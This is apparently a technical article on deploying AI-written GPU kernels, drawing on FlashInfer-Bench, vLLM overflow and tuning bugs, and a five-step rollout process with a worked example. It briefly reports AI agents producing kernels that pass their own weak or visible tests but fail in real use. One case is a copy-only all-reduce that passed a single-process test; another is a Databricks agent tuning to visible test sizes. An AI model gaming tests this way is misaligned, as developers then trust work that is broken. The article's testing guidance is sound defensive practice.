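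In the first version of the paper, even the best agent's code was slower overall than production code, with an aggregate speedup of 0.94 according to the abstract. That version tested three agents on 88 smaller parts using an H100, while the current one tests newer models on a B200 and includes whole layers. The current figures replace the old one, so agents now beat production kernels one at a time. Comparing the two versions doesn't show how much the agents improved, because the tasks and hardware also changed.

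A kernel needs testing in the setup where it will run, as one failure from the first version shows. An all-reduce kernel adds up numbers held by several GPUs. One agent's test program used a single process, where the sum equals the input, so a kernel that only copied its input passed. On four GPUs, that kernel gave the wrong sum every time.

### Replacing kernels in a running server

In *FLASHINFER-BENCH*, Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a system that moves AI-written kernels from the benchmark into a working server. They collected test cases by running three language models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,600 cases for 41 kernel definitions. The benchmark stores the shapes of the inputs, and also their actual values when those affect speed or correctness. These cases are more realistic than random ones,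 but a company whose customers submit long documents would still need to record its own.

Before the server starts, the system discards kernels with excessive errors and builds a table of the fastest remaining kernel for each shape. At each call, the server looks up the shape and runs the listed kernel. The original kernel remains as a fallback, and switching the system off sends every call back to it. A lookup takes 1 to 2 microseconds, and it added less than 0.8% to total request time.

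To test the replacement, Xing and colleagues swapped three versions of a normalization kernel into a server running Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the version by Gemini 2.5 Pro as faster than the original, but at a batch size of 64 it was slower:

| Kernel | Kernel time | Request time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

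The experiment therefore shows that a slow kernel delays the user's request, but it has no example of an AI-written kernel speeding up a request at this batch size. Each request time is an average of only four requests, so the difference between 934 and 939 could be noise.

Xing and colleagues also analyzed 32 incorrect kernels written by models from 2025. Thirty did not compile, so they could not be deployed and do harm. The other two failed while running or returned wrong numbers. The wrong numbers came mainly from mistakes in calculating the padding for large inputs, and a kernel with such a mistake can pass every test on small inputs.

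### A vLLM kernel that failed on large inputs

vLLM's developers documented a similar failure in their own code in February 2026. The kernel for expert layers finds the place of each output row in memory by multiplying the row's number by the row's length. It did this with 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed about 2.1 billion. With 40,000 tokens the kernel worked. With 100,000 tokens, each sent to six experts, and rows of 4,096 numbers, the product reaches 2.46 billion, and the kernel crashed.

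vLLM's tests included no case that large, according to haosdent (2026), the developer who wrote *Fix fused MoE int32 overflow*. The crash occurred only when vLLM did not split large inputs into chunks. The splitting had kept the kernel within a safe range, although nothing in the kernel enforced that range.

The first fix used 64-bit integers for all the distances between rows and columns. It stopped the crash but made the kernel about 60 times slower on small GPUs such as NVIDIA's GB10, because the longer integers take up more registers, and the maintainers withdrew it. haosdent's replacement uses 64 bits only for the row number and adds a 100,000-token case to the tests. A user confirmed that the new fix restored the speed on the GB10.

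After vLLM adopted the replacement, another user reported a slowdown on AMD's Strix Halo chip. With both changes applied, the chip generated text 6% more slowly than with neither and took 58% longer to produce the first token. The first change alone had caused a 5% slowdown, and the report doesn't isolate the effect of the second. Each version of the kernel had worked on the sizes and GPUs its developers measured, though nobody in the discussion says that an autotuner or an AI agent produced it.

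Tuned settings can cause the same problem. *Add A100 tuned config for E=64,N=1408* (varjoranta, 2026) proposed settings for an expert layer, chosen by timing 432 candidates at each of 18 batch sizes. The settings made the kernel 3% to 11% faster at the reported sizes from 16 tokens up, but an automated reviewer pointed out that they were slower than the default at 1 to 8 tokens. The default was among the 432 candidates, so the tuner probably picked slower settings because of noise in the timings.

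varjoranta could not fix this by deleting the entries for small sizes. When a size is missing, vLLM uses the entry for the nearest one, so a single token would have received the setting for 16. The revised proposal lists the default setting explicitly for 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens.

In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin describe how an AI agent at the software company Databricks produced a kernel that did well on the sizes in the visible tests and poorly on others. They now keep some tests hidden from the agent and store each winning kernel with the shape it is safe for.

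### Deploying a kernel in five steps

A developer can limit the damage from such failures by deploying new code in this order:

1. Record the tested range with the code. The record should list the sizes, modes, data types, GPU and software versions in the tests. PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes* describes a way to give a dimension a minimum and maximum in the code itself. This step catches attempts to reuse a kernel for a case that nobody tested. It costs little, but someone has to update the record whenever the code changes. The record should also list the individual sizes tested, because eight sizes between 1 and 4,096 say little about some of the others.

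2. Send inputs outside the range to the old version. This rule would have prevented the slowdown in GPT-5.5's Fourier transform. FlashInfer, the kernel library used in Xing and colleagues' work, similarly ends its search for a tuned setting with a safe default that every routine must provide. The developer has to keep the old version working, and the check takes time. A lookup of 1 to 2 microseconds equals 9% to 18% of the running time of the original normalization kernel, so it could cancel a small speedup if the GPU has to wait for it. The old version may have limits too, and beyond those the program should split the input or refuse it.

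3. Compare the old and new versions on a sample of live traffic. For 1% of calls, say, the program runs both versions on separate copies of the input, returns the old answer and compares the answers and times. This catches faults inside the recorded range, such as an untested size or unusual data. If the service makes a million calls a day, 10,000 comparisons have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 0.03% of calls. The cost is about 1% more work for that kernel, plus memory for the copies. The sample should include every new shape at least once, or it may miss rare ones.

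4. Log which version served each shape and how fast. This catches a fallback that nobody intended. vLLM prints a warning when it finds no tuned settings for an expert layer, and danisereb (2026) responded to one by tuning the layer for the B200. In another case, which danisereb describes in *Fix fallback to default tactic* (2026), vLLM was using a default even though FlashInfer's autotuner was available. Logging takes storage, and timing every call can slow the program, so it is better to count all calls but time only some.

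5. Retest after any change of hardware, compiler or workload. This catches settings that no longer fit and speedups that no longer exist. It costs another round of tests, and possibly a new search. The developer can automate much of it by having the program compare the current GPU and software with the record from the first step.

Live traffic helps in the third step because invented data can exercise the wrong code. When Oliaro and colleagues compared real requests with random tokens in a model with 128 experts, only 4 of the 16 busiest experts were the same for both. Production tuners can also use unrealistic data. FlashInfer's developers had to correct one that assigned tokens only to experts 0 to 7, however many experts the model had.

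The comparison also needs a sensible error limit, since two correct kernels may round differently. Oliaro and colleagues set theirs by running the production code repeatedly and measuring how much its output varied. A developer can do the same with the old version. Comparing the whole model's output also helps, because an error too small to notice in one layer can grow in later ones.

Their tests on two GPUs show why the fifth step has to include a correctness check. Their own implementation of YOLOv10, an object detector, matched the reference on a B200. On an H200, it appeared to have 2.61 times lower latency, but its output failed the comparison with the reference. Measuring only speed would have made this failure look like an improvement.

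The old version can also improve. Oliaro and colleagues compared vLLM releases from March and July 2026 on the same 13 models. The median model's throughput rose by only 3% on the H200 and 7% on the B200, but one model became 2.8 times as fast on the B200. Another model's throughput fell by 17% on one GPU and 13% on the other. A custom kernel that was worth using in March may therefore be slowing the program down by July. The researchers' benchmark checks daily for a new vLLM release and measures the models again if there is one.

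Some programs retune automatically. When the server starts, vLLM's *kernel warmup* code times FlashInfer's alternative kernels and sends the results to all the GPUs so that they run the same ones. This adjusts for a change of GPU but doesn't correct a poor choice of test sizes. FlashInfer (2026) divides token counts into ranges for tuning and warns that the boundaries suit today's largest tiles and may need changing for future kernels.

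### A prompt outside the tested range

Suppose a developer has tested a new kernel for a language-model layer on an H100 with 1 to 4,096 rows, and the record lists that range. A user submits a document of 5,000 tokens, which gives the layer 5,000 rows. Because this is outside the range, the program runs the old kernel. The user gets the right answer but waits as long as before the optimization.

The log records the input size of 5,000 rows, the use of the old version and the running time. After a week of logging, inputs above 4,096 rows make up 2% of calls but 15% of the layer's running time, so extending the range is worth the effort. The developer tests the new kernel at 4,100, 5,000, 6,000 and 8,192 rows. It is correct at all four sizes and 1.3 times as fast as the old version at the first three, but only 0.7 times as fast at 8,192. The developer therefore considers extending the range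 to 6,000 rows.

Before changing the limit, the developer runs both versions on a sample of live calls between 4,097 and 6,000 rows, while users still receive the old kernel's answers. The outputs differ at 4,611 rows. The new kernel has a separate path for long inputs that reads four rows at a time, and it drops the last three. All four test sizes were multiples of four, so the tests could not expose the mistake. The developer fixes the path, adds 4,611 to the tests and repeats the comparison before raising the limit.

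Later the company moves the service to B200s. The record lists only the H100, so every call uses the old kernel until the developer repeats the tests on the B200.
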